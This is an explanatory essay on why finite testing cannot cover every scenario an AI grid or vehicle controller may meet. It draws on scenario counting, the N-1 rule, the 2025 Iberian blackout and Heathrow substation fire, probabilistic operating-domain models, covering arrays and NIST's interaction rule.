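# Why testing cannot cover every scenario an AI-controlled system may meet, and how much assurance it can give

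## The argument that finite tests miss rare combinations

People usually test an AI system in real or simulated situations to find out whether it is fit to control something important. But a system that runs a power grid or a car meets conditions that vary in many ways at once, and the possible combinations far outnumber the tests that anyone can run. Computer scientists have argued since at least 1969 about how much a finite set of passed tests can show about untested cases. This question has become more pressing with neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a person wrote.

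David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made the case against testing in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025), using the example of a hypothetical AI power grid controller. In tests, the controller has coped with equipment failures in many kinds of weather. Then a transformer, which changes the voltage between parts of the grid, overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts the output of renewable plants. No test included that combination, and the controller fails catastrophically.

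Alongside the example, Dalrymple makes three criticisms of testing. First, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible scenarios. Second, when they find a fault, engineers tend to patch only that case and may create a new fault. For example, if the controller wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high, a rule against shutdowns at high demand will also block the emergency shutdown needed after a real equipment failure. Third, tests give no quantitative guarantee, because they show only how the system behaved in the tested conditions, not how it would behave in others, such as several substations failing together in a cyberattack. Dalrymple concludes that testing suits low-stakes uses but is inadequate for critical infrastructure, where developers should prove mathematically that a system stays within stated limits.

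The charge about patches has support from well before neural networks. Parnas (1985) observed in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that programmers often create new problems when they correct old ones, because they have to remember too much about how the parts of a program depend on each other. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) described large systems that had been fixed so many times that the next fix was as likely to lower reliability as to raise it. But this is a complaint about repair more than about testing, since a tester who reran the patched controller with an equipment failure at high demand would catch the fault in Dalrymple's example. The lasting problem is that test results from before a patch describe a system that no longer exists. This matters a good deal for a neural network, because retraining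 it to fix one case can change its behaviour in many others.

### The basic terms

A scenario is a particular set of conditions, with their timing, in which the system has to act, such as air at 38 °C, one transformer near its limit, and cloud arriving at two in the afternoon. Timing is included because a controller that copes when the cloud arrives before the transformer overheats may fail when the order is reversed. The test suite is the set of scenarios that testers run. The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the system's owner intends and permits it to work. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines this domain mathematically by listing the values each condition can take and forming every combination of one value from each list. A heatwave hotter than any listed temperature is outside the domain, and a failure there is at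 least a mistake about where to use the controller.

Two grids can share an operating domain but differ in their operational profile, which is how often each kind of scenario occurs in real use. Heatwaves, for example, are common in Seville and rare in Glasgow. A system's failure rate (failures per hour, per decision or per mile) therefore depends on the profile, and the same software can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. The appropriate unit depends on what the system does. Littlewood and Strigini consider a rate over time appropriate for a system that actively controls a dangerous process, as a grid controller does. For an emergency shut-down system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, they prefer the probability of failure each time it has to act.

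Each test also needs a test oracle, the person or program that decides whether the system's response was right, and the results are only as reliable as that oracle. A line of code can check a voltage limit. Judging whether the controller should have cut off one district to save three others is harder, and the oracle may then be a panel of engineers or a second AI model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a model used as a judge makes errors of its own, which someone must evaluate in turn.

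Assurance is justified confidence that a stated safety claim is true. The claim must be specific enough for evidence to support or undermine it, such as "on this grid, the controller overloads a transformer less than once in ten million hours" rather than "the controller is safe". Even professional testers find it difficult to judge when the evidence is sufficient. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing practitioners at nine companies that work on autonomous driving. The companies had established ways of producing evidence, from simulation to tests on public roads, but important gaps remained in how they judged whether that evidence was comprehensive enough.

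### Why a bridge is easier to test than a program

If a bridge holds a parked forty-tonne lorry, an engineer can infer that it will also hold any lighter lorry in the same position, because a heavier load strains the bridge more. Engineers can also build for loads well above any that the bridge will carry. Inferring from one load to another depends on structural theory as well as on the test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites figures that put the collapse rate at about a quarter within the decade for bridges built in the 1870s, and at under 0.4% per decade later, after civil engineers understood structures better.

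A program can work at two nearby inputs and still fail between them. For example, it may work at 34 °C and 36 °C but fail at exactly 35 °C because the programmer wrote one instruction for "above 35" and another for "below 35" and forgot 35 itself. Littlewood and Strigini gave this as a reason why engineers cannot over-build software as they over-build bridges. They wrote that software failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", rather than from too much of a stress that an engineer could identify and increase in a test. Parnas made the same point by comparing kinds of product. In a continuous system, small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output, so an engineer can infer how the system behaves between tested inputs. Older digital devices with few states are not continuous, but an engineer can test every state. Software has too many states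 to test them all, and it lacks the continuity needed to infer how it behaves in the untested ones.

Better workmanship would not remove the difficulty, as the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proved in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* (1992). If flipping any single bit in a computer store of *n* bits changed the stored value by at most one unit, no two values could be more than *n* units apart, because at most *n* flips turn any setting of the store into any other. But *n* bits can hold 2ⁿ different values. Under that rule, 27 bits could cover a range of only 27 units, whereas engineers routinely use 27 bits to hold the whole numbers from 0 to 134,217,727. They can do so only because some flips have very large effects. Flipping the leading bit changes the value by 67,108,864.

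This picture only partly fits neural networks. Most networks are chains of continuous functions, so a small enough change in the input produces a small change in the raw output. How small the input change must be depends on how sharply the output can vary. Suppose the controller sets the load on a transformer whose limit is 100% of its rating, and in a test at 35 °C it chooses 90%. If engineers know that the setting cannot move by more than 2 percentage points per degree, that single test shows that the load stays within the limit from 30 to 40 °C, with the other conditions unchanged. If they know only that it cannot move by more than 1,000 points per degree, the test covers just a hundredth of a degree on either side. Covering a range of 20 degrees then takes about 1,000 tests instead of two, and covering the combinations of three such inputs takes at least a billion.

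Trained networks do have such steep places. Image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A controller also often has to choose between actions, such as opening a circuit breaker or leaving it closed, and the threshold behind that choice turns a smooth score into a jump. Littlewood and Strigini's remark therefore applies to neural networks as a warning about what testers cannot rule out. A network may well be smooth over most of its operating domain, but testers can use that smoothness only if they know a tight limit on how steep the network can be.

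### Three claims in one argument

The case against testing conflates three claims, any one of which could be true without the others: that nobody can run every scenario, that nobody can sample enough scenarios to show that failures are very rare, and that nobody can test a condition they did not think of.

Dijkstra had proved the point about running every scenario, for a single component, two decades before the note on bits. *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Running all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 million billion, would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. This led to Dijkstra's famous conclusion that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". On its own, the sentence is too strong, because a tester who can run every input in a finite set does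 show that no bugs remain for those inputs, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes. In its original context, the sentence closes an argument about black boxes, mechanisms that an observer judges only by their inputs and outputs.

The multiplier also shows that we can conclude little from the number of possible cases alone. People rely on multipliers every day, though nobody has spent the 10,000 years it would take to test every case. In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra proposed studying the internal structure until you can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well. Physical conditions can be grouped in a similar way. Air at 31.2 °C and air at 31.3 °C count as two scenarios, but one test can cover both for almost any safety question. Some conditions also have a natural order. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency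 Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* uses the rule that a slippery road is never less demanding than one with good grip, so a test on the slippery road can stand in for many others. If a few hundred scenarios really do represent billions, testing only that tiny fraction is not a defect.

Someone has to justify the grouping, which is difficult when the controller is a neural network. A hot day is harder on an electrical transformer than a mild day, but it may not be harder for the controller. A network trained mostly on hot days might handle those well and behave unexpectedly on mild ones. An engineer can settle this kind of question for a multiplier by reading the circuit diagram. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes AI systems as opaque, with behaviour that comes from millions of parameters instead of explicit rules. An engineer cannot read those parameters the way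 they can read a circuit diagram.

According to *JTA* (2026), a proposal for testing safety-critical software, validation problems rarely come from simply having too few test cases. Testers are often unsure whether their equipment can produce the intended scenario, or whether its output will show if the system passed. For example, a team may want to test how a system handles an overheating transformer under cloud in a heatwave, but have a simulator that doesn't model transformers heating up.

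A random sample of scenarios, drawn according to the operational profile, limits the plausible failure rate about equally well whether there are a million possible scenarios or a trillion trillion, just as a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. The difficulty is how rare the failures have to be. Sifakis puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in roughly 11,400 years of continuous running. Littlewood and Strigini show statistically that no practical period of failure-free testing alone can demonstrate a rate of that order.

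Dalrymple is therefore right that tests can't give a quantitative guarantee for all conditions, but the claim is too broad, because tests can support some numerical estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this in the earlier paper with Skalse. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate in the same operating domain is probably below one per million miles. They add that this inference may fail when the world changes, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get to know them.

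Tests also miss some conditions because nobody thought of them. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, acknowledges that a list of failures can include only what the team and the people affected can imagine. Where no sign of a failure has appeared, it has evaluators record the matter as unresolved rather than safe. The cyberattack is a good example of this problem, at least for a team that had listed only weather and worn-out equipment. No combination of those conditions includes an attacker, so running ten times as many tests from the same list would not help. Dalrymple's heatwave is a poor example, because heat, cloud and overheating transformers are all familiar. Testers who listed them and worked through the combinations would have reached the fatal one. Covering arrays, which are short lists of tests that contain every pair or triple of settings, would have reduced the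 number of tests they needed.

Proof has this difficulty too. Dalrymple says that a proven limit holds only while the real grid stays consistent with the mathematical model, and wants operators to monitor continuously whether it does. A team that left the attacker out of its tests may well do the same in its model. Real operation, by contrast, includes conditions that nobody listed, but a record of it can contain only those that have already occurred.

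## Describing and counting the scenarios

To test Dalrymple's combination of heat, cloud and an overheating transformer, testers must first list those three things as features that vary. Each feature is called a condition, and its possible settings are its levels. With a list of conditions and levels, testers can count the scenarios in an operating domain, choose which to run, and report which they left out.

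A simplified controller for a regional power grid, for example, sets the output of power stations, switches lines in and out, and can cut off some customers to protect the rest. Its designers describe the operating domain with 20 conditions: air temperature; wind speed; cloud cover; demand; the error in the demand forecast; the loading of each of three large transformers; the output of gas plants, of wind farms, of solar farms and of rooftop panels; the voltage in the north and in the south; the flow to neighbouring grids; the charge in the batteries; the number of lines out for repair; the state of the switchgear; the share of sensors that work; and the delay in control signals. They give each condition five levels, which for air temperature are below 0 °C, 0 to 15 °C, 15 to 25 °C, 25 to 35 °C, and above 35 °C.

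A scenario takes one level from each condition, so there are 5²⁰ scenarios, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Running them all at one simulation a second would take about 3 million years. Many of the combinations can't happen, such as full output from solar farms under thick cloud. Even if the designers could rule out 99% of them as impossible, running the rest would take about 30,000 years.

The total depends on the designers' choices as much as on the grid. Using ten levels per condition instead of five would multiply the total by 2²⁰, or about a million. Using two would leave only about a million scenarios, which one computer could run in 12 days. The testers could then claim to have run every scenario, though each would represent an enormous range of real situations. A claim of full coverage therefore means little without the list of scenarios it refers to.

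### What the levels leave out

The level "above 35 °C" groups a 36 °C day with a 46 °C day, while its cut-off separates two days that differ by a tenth of a degree. A tester who runs that level at 38 °C can mark it as covered without learning how the system behaves at 46 °C.

Time cut-offs have the same effect. On the scale European grid operators use to classify incidents, high voltage is a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds, according to the part of the investigators' report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The high voltage helped disconnect power stations, but it was too brief to count as a violation.

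If the designers leave a condition off the list, it stays fixed in the simulation at whatever value the simulator's programmers assumed, and they usually assume that equipment works as specified. The grid controller's list has no entry for a power station that fails to follow instructions, so every power station follows them in all 9.5 × 10¹³ scenarios.

The list also describes a single moment, but a grid's condition depends on what happened earlier. A transformer is hotter on the third day of a heatwave than on the first, even if the air temperature and the load are the same. Planners have begun to allow for this. In Axios' *The grid's climate stress test*, Aidan Tuohy of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit, describes a shift from planning for a single peak hour to planning for long periods of extreme heat.

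Adding time makes the count far larger. If every condition can change once an hour, two successive hours allow about 9 × 10²⁷ histories, and a full day allows 5⁴⁸⁰, a number with 336 digits. Most of these histories are unrealistic. Temperature, for example, does not jump from freezing to 40 °C and back in successive hours. But even if no condition can move by more than one level an hour, the count for a day still has 215 digits.

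Testers can get back to a manageable number by fixing the starting point and limiting the events. Suppose three of the 20 conditions change, one after another, each to one of its four other levels. There are 20 × 19 × 18 ways to choose the three conditions and their order, and 4³ ways to choose the new levels. That makes about 440,000 sequences, which would take five days to simulate. The result applies only to that starting point and doesn't cover sequences with a fourth event.

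### The N-1 rule

Grid operators had too many possible scenarios to check long before anyone proposed an AI controller. They limit the problem with a rule called N-1, which requires a grid with N elements, such as lines, transformers and generators, to survive the loss of any one of them. *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule as a fundamental reliability standard that helps prevent one failure from cascading into a large blackout.

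For a grid with 5,000 elements, the number of cases grows quickly with the number of simultaneous losses:

| Elements lost together | Cases to check | Time at one simulation a second |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5,000 | 83 minutes |
| Two | about 12.5 million | 145 days |
| Three | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | 660 years |

Operators could not check even the single losses under every combination of weather, demand and voltage, because 5,000 losses across 9.5 × 10¹³ scenarios make almost 5 × 10¹⁷ cases. Instead, they check the losses against the grid conditions forecast for the next day, and again against current conditions. EPRI describes control-room software that repeats such checks automatically, for example every five or ten minutes. The N-1 rule is manageable because much of the checking happens during operation, when most of the conditions are already known.

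In Britain the standard also covers a fault that occurs while another element is out for planned work, which engineers write as N-1-1. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), from Great Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, calls these "secured events", which the grid must withstand, and notes that worse events outside the list may still occur. The planned outage adds little work if operators know which element is out, because they then have 4,999 further losses to check rather than 12.5 million pairs.

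The rule gives operators time to rearrange the grid after one loss, on the assumption that a second is unlikely to follow at once. But a second loss quickly followed the first in the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. A wire broke and disconnected a 400-kilovolt line. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the grid fell unexpectedly, and other lines began to overload.

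A learned model may also fail to cope with a loss that the grid itself would survive. Dogoulis and colleagues tested neural networks that predict how current flows through a grid, which conventional software calculates accurately but more slowly. The models did well on two small standard test grids while every line was in service. When the researchers removed one line, the error rose by a factor of 10 to 100 in most cases. For one model on the 14-node grid, the mean squared error rose from 0.051 to 1.467. Retraining that model on data in which about one case in ten had a line missing reduced the error to 0.078. The remedy was fairly easy, but only because the researchers had thought to include missing lines. A conventional N-1 study shows only that the grid could survive a loss if the controller acted well, so testers need to run the AI controller itself through each loss.

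### Conditions that share a cause

To decide which combinations to test, testers need to know how often each one occurs as well as how many there are. They can work this out by multiplying the frequencies of the individual conditions, but this is reliable only if the conditions are independent. Suppose a heatwave, an overheating transformer and a shortfall of renewable power are each present in 1% of hours. If they are independent, all three coincide in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all hours, or one hour in a million. A year has about 8,766 hours, so that is one hour in about 114 years, and a tester might reasonably leave such a combination for last.

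But hot weather can make transformers overheat, and the still air that often comes with a heatwave slows wind turbines. Suppose that during a heatwave the chance of overheating is 20% and the chance of a shortfall is 10%. Heatwaves fill about 88 hours a year. If the heatwave is the only link between the other two conditions, all three coincide for about 1.75 hours a year (88 × 0.2 × 0.1). That is 200 times the result of the first calculation.

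The tester could not tell from the three separate rates whether the conditions tend to occur together. Overheating can still occur in 1% of hours overall when a fifth of those hours fall in heatwaves and the rest are scattered over the year. Three conditions that each occur in 1% of hours might never coincide, or they might always coincide, for 88 hours a year. Only knowledge of what causes the conditions can narrow this down. Engineers call an event a common cause when it produces several dangerous conditions at once. Axios reports another example, in which a heatwave raises demand for air-conditioning and makes some power plants less efficient.

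The independence assumption also underlies the N-1 rule, which treats losing two elements as much less likely than losing one. Two large power failures in 2025, neither caused by AI, show what happens when one cause removes several elements together.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 that day, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by 49 experts from regulators and grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of factors that pushed the voltage too high, rather than to a single root cause.

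The explanation involves reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing any work. Equipment lowers the local voltage when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it produces reactive power. Lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so taking load off them raises the voltage.

In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid oscillated in two episodes. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) traces the first to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant and describes the second as a well-known swing between Iberia and eastern Europe. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines, which reduced the load on each line. These steps also raised the voltage.

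From 12:32 the voltage climbed quickly. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, which cut off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed within two seconds by 928 megawatts across several provinces, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Each loss removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Automatic systems then cut off customers, which is the standard remedy when generation falls short. Bialek points out that this again reduced the load on the lines and pushed the voltage higher.

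By every operator's calculation the grid had been N-1 secure that morning, as the trade publication Digital Substation notes. Yet much of what went wrong was familiar. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, judges that the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". The main ones were these:

| Condition | What people knew beforehand |
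|---|---|
| Spanish wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage | The grid operator had identified the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules (UKERC) |
| Few plants were available to control the voltage | Planners knew the schedule, which had the fewest such plants recorded in 2025; one generator had dropped out the night before and nobody replaced it (EPRI) |
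| The permitted voltage, up to 435 kilovolts, left almost no margin before plants disconnected | The limit was in a Spanish grid rule from 1998 (Digital Substation) |
| Damping the oscillations raised the voltage | The physics was familiar and the rise was not unexpected, but people overlooked how the two problems interacted (Bialek) |
| Operators switched reactors, the coils that absorb reactive power, by hand | Operators knew this, since it was their normal practice (ENTSO-E) |
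| Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have | The operator's calculations assumed that every plant complied with the rules |
| Some plants had protection settings that disconnected them too early | The panel found the faulty settings when it investigated (Power Magazine) |
| Rooftop solar units disconnected in large numbers | Operators could not monitor most of these units (Power Magazine) |

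The order of events also mattered. Operators had disconnected some reactors when the oscillations briefly pulled the voltage down. Minutes later, at 12:32, the oscillations had died down and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts. But ENTSO-E found that only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at that time, and there was no time to connect the rest by hand. A test scenario that recorded only the oscillations and voltages at 12:32 would have looked harmless.

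Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, argues that no operator could have prepared for so many failures. The rules protect the grid against any one failure, whereas the incorrect disconnections amounted to "at least an N-9", meaning nine or more failures (Red Eléctrica, 2026). Red Eléctrica has an interest in this argument because Spain's regulator is investigating the company over the blackout. A grid of 5,000 elements has about 5 × 10²⁷ possible sets of nine, so nobody could have checked them all. But rising voltage linked these failures, and a tester looking for common causes could have started by asking what happens if the voltage in the south-west climbs quickly while few plants can bring it down.

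A simulation would have given the right answer only if it included how the plants actually behaved. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) states that the daily calculations always assumed that plants complied with the rules. The list of 20 conditions makes the same assumption. It was decisive, since simulations by panel members from outside the company found that the blackout would not have happened if the conventional plants had absorbed more reactive power.

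ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind, because no earlier blackout on the continental European grid had involved a cascade of disconnections with rising voltage. This is compatible with UKERC's judgement, since the outcome was new but most of the conditions behind it were not. Even the combination of conditions had a partial precedent. According to Power Magazine, the panel noted that the root causes were remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. Bialek notes that the causes of many of the disconnections are still unknown, because operators have so little data on small generators.

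### The Heathrow substation fire of March 2025

The fire that closed Heathrow Airport involved far less equipment, and the conditions for it had built up over decades. North Hyde substation in west London had three large transformers, two of which had stood close together since 1968 with no fire barrier between them. In July 2018, an oil sample from one of the pair showed high moisture in a bushing, the insulated connector through which high-voltage current enters. At that level, the guidance of the substation's owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, called for replacement. The company recorded the reading but did not act on it.

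Later maintenance might have revealed the reading, but the owner postponed it several times. One attempt failed in 2022 because of a problem on the neighbouring transformer. Another failed in 2024 because a defect at a nearby substation meant North Hyde could not be switched off. Faults in other equipment thus kept the damaged transformer in service. A review in 2022 had also found that the fire suppression system for the two old transformers was not working, and it was still not working when the fire started.

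On the night of 20 March 2025 the damaged bushing failed, most likely because of the moisture, and the transformer caught fire. The N-1 arrangement then worked as designed. The third transformer, more than 30 metres away, switched in automatically and no customer lost power. But the wind was blowing heat towards the control wiring of the second transformer, next to the first, and the second transformer disconnected 28 minutes after the first. The third transformer was undamaged but now shared a circuit with the second, so it lost its supply at the same moment. More than 71,000 customers lost power, including Heathrow.

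Heathrow had three independent supply points, but losing any one would stop critical systems, and the airport's engineers expected rerouting power to take 10 to 12 hours. Its managers knew this and had accepted it as a "high-impact, low-probability" risk because they expected the wider grid to be reliable. The grid companies knew that North Hyde supplied the airport, but told NESO that they had not known how badly losing one supply point would affect it.

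Someone had therefore recorded almost every condition in this chain: the moisture, the postponed maintenance, the broken fire suppression, the missing barrier, the shared circuit and the airport's slow recovery. The main exception was the wind direction that night. But nobody had put the records together, and NESO found that National Grid Electricity Transmission had no process for considering what the broken fire suppression and the postponed maintenance together meant for the whole site. Fixing any single item might not have prevented the outage. NESO could not establish whether a working suppression system would have made a difference, and the London Fire Brigade thought the initial failure had probably damaged the system anyway.

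Two transformers stood side by side with no working fire protection, so a fire in one made the loss of the other much more likely. A tester who multiplied their separate failure rates would have ignored this link and rated the loss of both as extremely unlikely.

### Putting probabilities on an operating domain

To account for such links, a tester needs a probability for each combination of conditions. The grid controller's operating domain would need 9.5 × 10¹³ probabilities, too many to write down one by one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a way to specify them with much less work, using automatic train operation as the main example.

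The modeller starts with a structured description of what exists in the domain, which features vary, and how they relate. The modeller then states how often each level of each condition occurs, regardless of everything else. For the grid controller, this takes only 80 numbers, four for each condition, because the fifth follows from the other four. Next, the modeller describes the dependencies as functions, for example that temperatures tend to be higher in summer than in winter. Algorithms then compute a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination while keeping the stated frequency of each level. In the heatwave example, the modeller would enter the three rates of 1% and the links between heat and the other two conditions, and the model would yield the 1.75 hours a year.

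Wiesbrock argues that the extra effort is justified because the results of testing an AI system depend on the mix of tests. Suppose an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would experience an accuracy of 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting their results according to the real proportions. For the same reason, Wiesbrock argues that a clever selection of combinations, such as a covering array, can't by itself show how accurate an AI system will be in use.

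A representative set of tests is still a poor way to find a dangerous coincidence. With the linked probabilities, heat, overheating and a shortfall occur together in one hour in 5,000, so a random sample of 1,000 hours would probably contain no example. Testers can nevertheless use the model to see that the coincidence deserves its own test, because it is much more likely than the one hour in a million they would calculate by treating the events as independent.

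The results then depend on the links the modeller enters between conditions. Weather records can show how temperature and wind vary together. No comparable record would have shown how often a fire in one North Hyde transformer disables the next, because such fires are so rare. Before 2025, the last fire in an in-service transformer on that owner's network was in 2013. An engineer would have had to look at the site, notice how close together the two transformers stood, and estimate the link by judgement. If the modeller enters no link between two conditions, the algorithm treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities, as the careless tester did.

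## Choosing tests that cover combinations

Testers can make sure that their tests include a coincidence of conditions even if they cannot estimate how often it occurs. Dalrymple's argument is about whole scenarios, and the grid controller has 9.5 × 10¹³ of them because each one fixes all 20 conditions. But the failure in Dalrymple's example needs only heat, cloud and an overheating transformer. If the controller fails whenever those three occur together, any test that contains them will reveal the failure, whatever the other 17 conditions are. The same test also covers 1,139 other groups of three conditions, so a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover every such group, even though they are a tiny fraction of the scenarios.

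A t-way combination sets t of the conditions to particular levels and leaves the rest open. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once. Testers call an array of strength 2 "pairwise".

### A covering array built by hand

Suppose a tester has three conditions with two levels each. The air is mild or at heatwave temperatures, the transformer is normal or overheating, and the sky is clear or cloudy. That makes eight scenarios, and the tester wants to cover every pair of levels in as few tests as possible. The air and transformer levels form four pairs, which need four separate tests, so the tester writes those first and then fills in the sky.

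Suppose test 1 has a clear sky. The array must include mild air with cloud, and only tests 1 and 2 have mild air, so test 2 must be cloudy. The array must also include a normal transformer with cloud, and only tests 1 and 3 have a normal transformer, so test 3 must be cloudy. Finally, it must include a heatwave with a clear sky. Only tests 3 and 4 have a heatwave, and test 3 is cloudy, so test 4 must be clear.

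| Test | Air | Transformer | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mild | normal | clear |
| 2 | mild | overheating | cloudy |
| 3 | heatwave | normal | cloudy |
| 4 | heatwave | overheating | clear |

These four tests contain all 12 pairs, each exactly once, but none of them combines a heatwave, an overheating transformer and cloud. If the tester had made the sky in test 1 cloudy, the same steps would have produced the other four scenarios, including the fatal one. Both lists are valid pairwise arrays, so a team that covers every pair will find this failure only by luck.

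With three two-level conditions, an array of strength 3 contains all eight scenarios, so it saves tests only when there are more conditions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an array for ten two-level conditions that contains every 3-way combination in 13 tests, while running every scenario would take 1,024.

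### How the number of tests grows

With n conditions of v levels each, there are C(n, t) ways to choose t conditions and vᵗ ways to set their levels, where C(n, t) = n!/(t!(n−t)!). The grid controller therefore has 1,140 × 125 = 142,500 3-way combinations. An array needs at least 125 tests to cover them all, or vᵗ in the general case, because each test covers only one of the 125 settings of any given trio.

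Real arrays are larger because tests inevitably repeat some combinations. Random tests give a rough estimate of how much larger. Suppose testers choose each level at random, with all five equally likely. One test then contains a given 3-way combination with probability 1/125, and the probability that N tests all miss it is (1 − 1/125)ᴺ. Multiplying this by 142,500 gives the average number of combinations still missing, which falls below one after about 1,500 tests. At least one suite of that size must therefore cover every combination, because if every suite missed at least one, the average would be at least one.

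By the same reasoning, covering every t-way combination of n conditions with v levels each takes about vᵗ × ln(C(n, t) × vᵗ) random tests. The number of conditions appears only inside the logarithm, so adding conditions increases the number of tests slowly, while adding levels or raising the strength t increases it quickly. With five levels per condition, 3-way coverage would take about 1,500 random tests for a controller with 20 conditions and about 2,400 for one with 200. A controller with 20 conditions of ten levels each would need about 14,000.

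For the 20 conditions with five levels, the figures are:

| Conditions taken together | Combinations | Fewest tests possible in principle | Chance that 1,000 random tests contain a given combination | Random tests until less than one combination is missing on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 | almost 100% | about 210 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 | 99.97% | about 1,500 |
| 4 | about 3 million | 625 | 80% | about 9,300 |
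| 5 | about 48 million | 3,125 | 27% | about 55,000 |
| 6 | about 606 million | 15,625 | 6% | about 316,000 |

A random suite of 1,000 tests is thus almost certain to contain any particular 3-way combination, though it will probably miss about 46 of the 142,500. It has only a 6% chance of containing a particular 6-way combination. Full 6-way coverage is still feasible with a simulator. At one simulation a second, 316,000 random tests take less than four days, whereas testing every scenario would take 3 million years. However, the tests cannot be drawn from the operational profile, because a representative sample would contain too few heatwaves.

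Building an array systematically takes fewer tests than choosing tests at random. Kuhn and colleagues report that for 20 conditions, NIST's free program ACTS produced 3-way arrays of 209 tests with four levels per condition and 757 with six, which suggests about 420 for the controller's five. Random suites needed about three times as many tests to cover the same combinations. In practice, too, the number of tests grows slowly as conditions are added. With six levels and strength 4, ACTS needed 3,843 tests for ten conditions and 6,291 for 20. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, which gives the sizes of known arrays, includes one for 160 conditions with 13,908 tests. Testers can also specify in ACTS which levels exclude each other, so that it does not pair full solar output with thick cloud.

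Kuhn and colleagues found that a random test suite the same size as a 3-way array for 20 conditions covers about 97% of the 3-way combinations. That may be good enough for a single fault. But if a program has ten independent faults, each triggered by a different 3-way combination, the chance that the random suite contains all ten triggers is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. However, a very compact array may contain fewer combinations of four or more conditions than a random suite of equal size.

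### The interaction rule

Covering every group of three or six conditions is useful only if failures depend on that few. NIST began to study this in 1999 by counting how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure in existing records. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large scientific database system that NASA was developing. They compared the results with 15 years of medical device recalls and with the bug databases of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 guide adds flaws in network security software and a program called TCAS, in which researchers had planted errors. The table gives the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger with the stated number of conditions or fewer:

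| Records | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device recalls | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS (planted errors) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. One or two conditions trigger most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. No failure in these records needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* says the limit of six has held for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports. Its *Combinatorial testing* (updated in 2025) says nobody has found a failure that needed more than six since the first studies. Research on designing such tests still starts from the rule, as in *An Extensive Empirical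 Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

*Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes a medical device error that required four conditions at once. It appeared only when the device had administered a dose on demand, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. Each condition is ordinary, but pairwise tests would probably have missed the combination.

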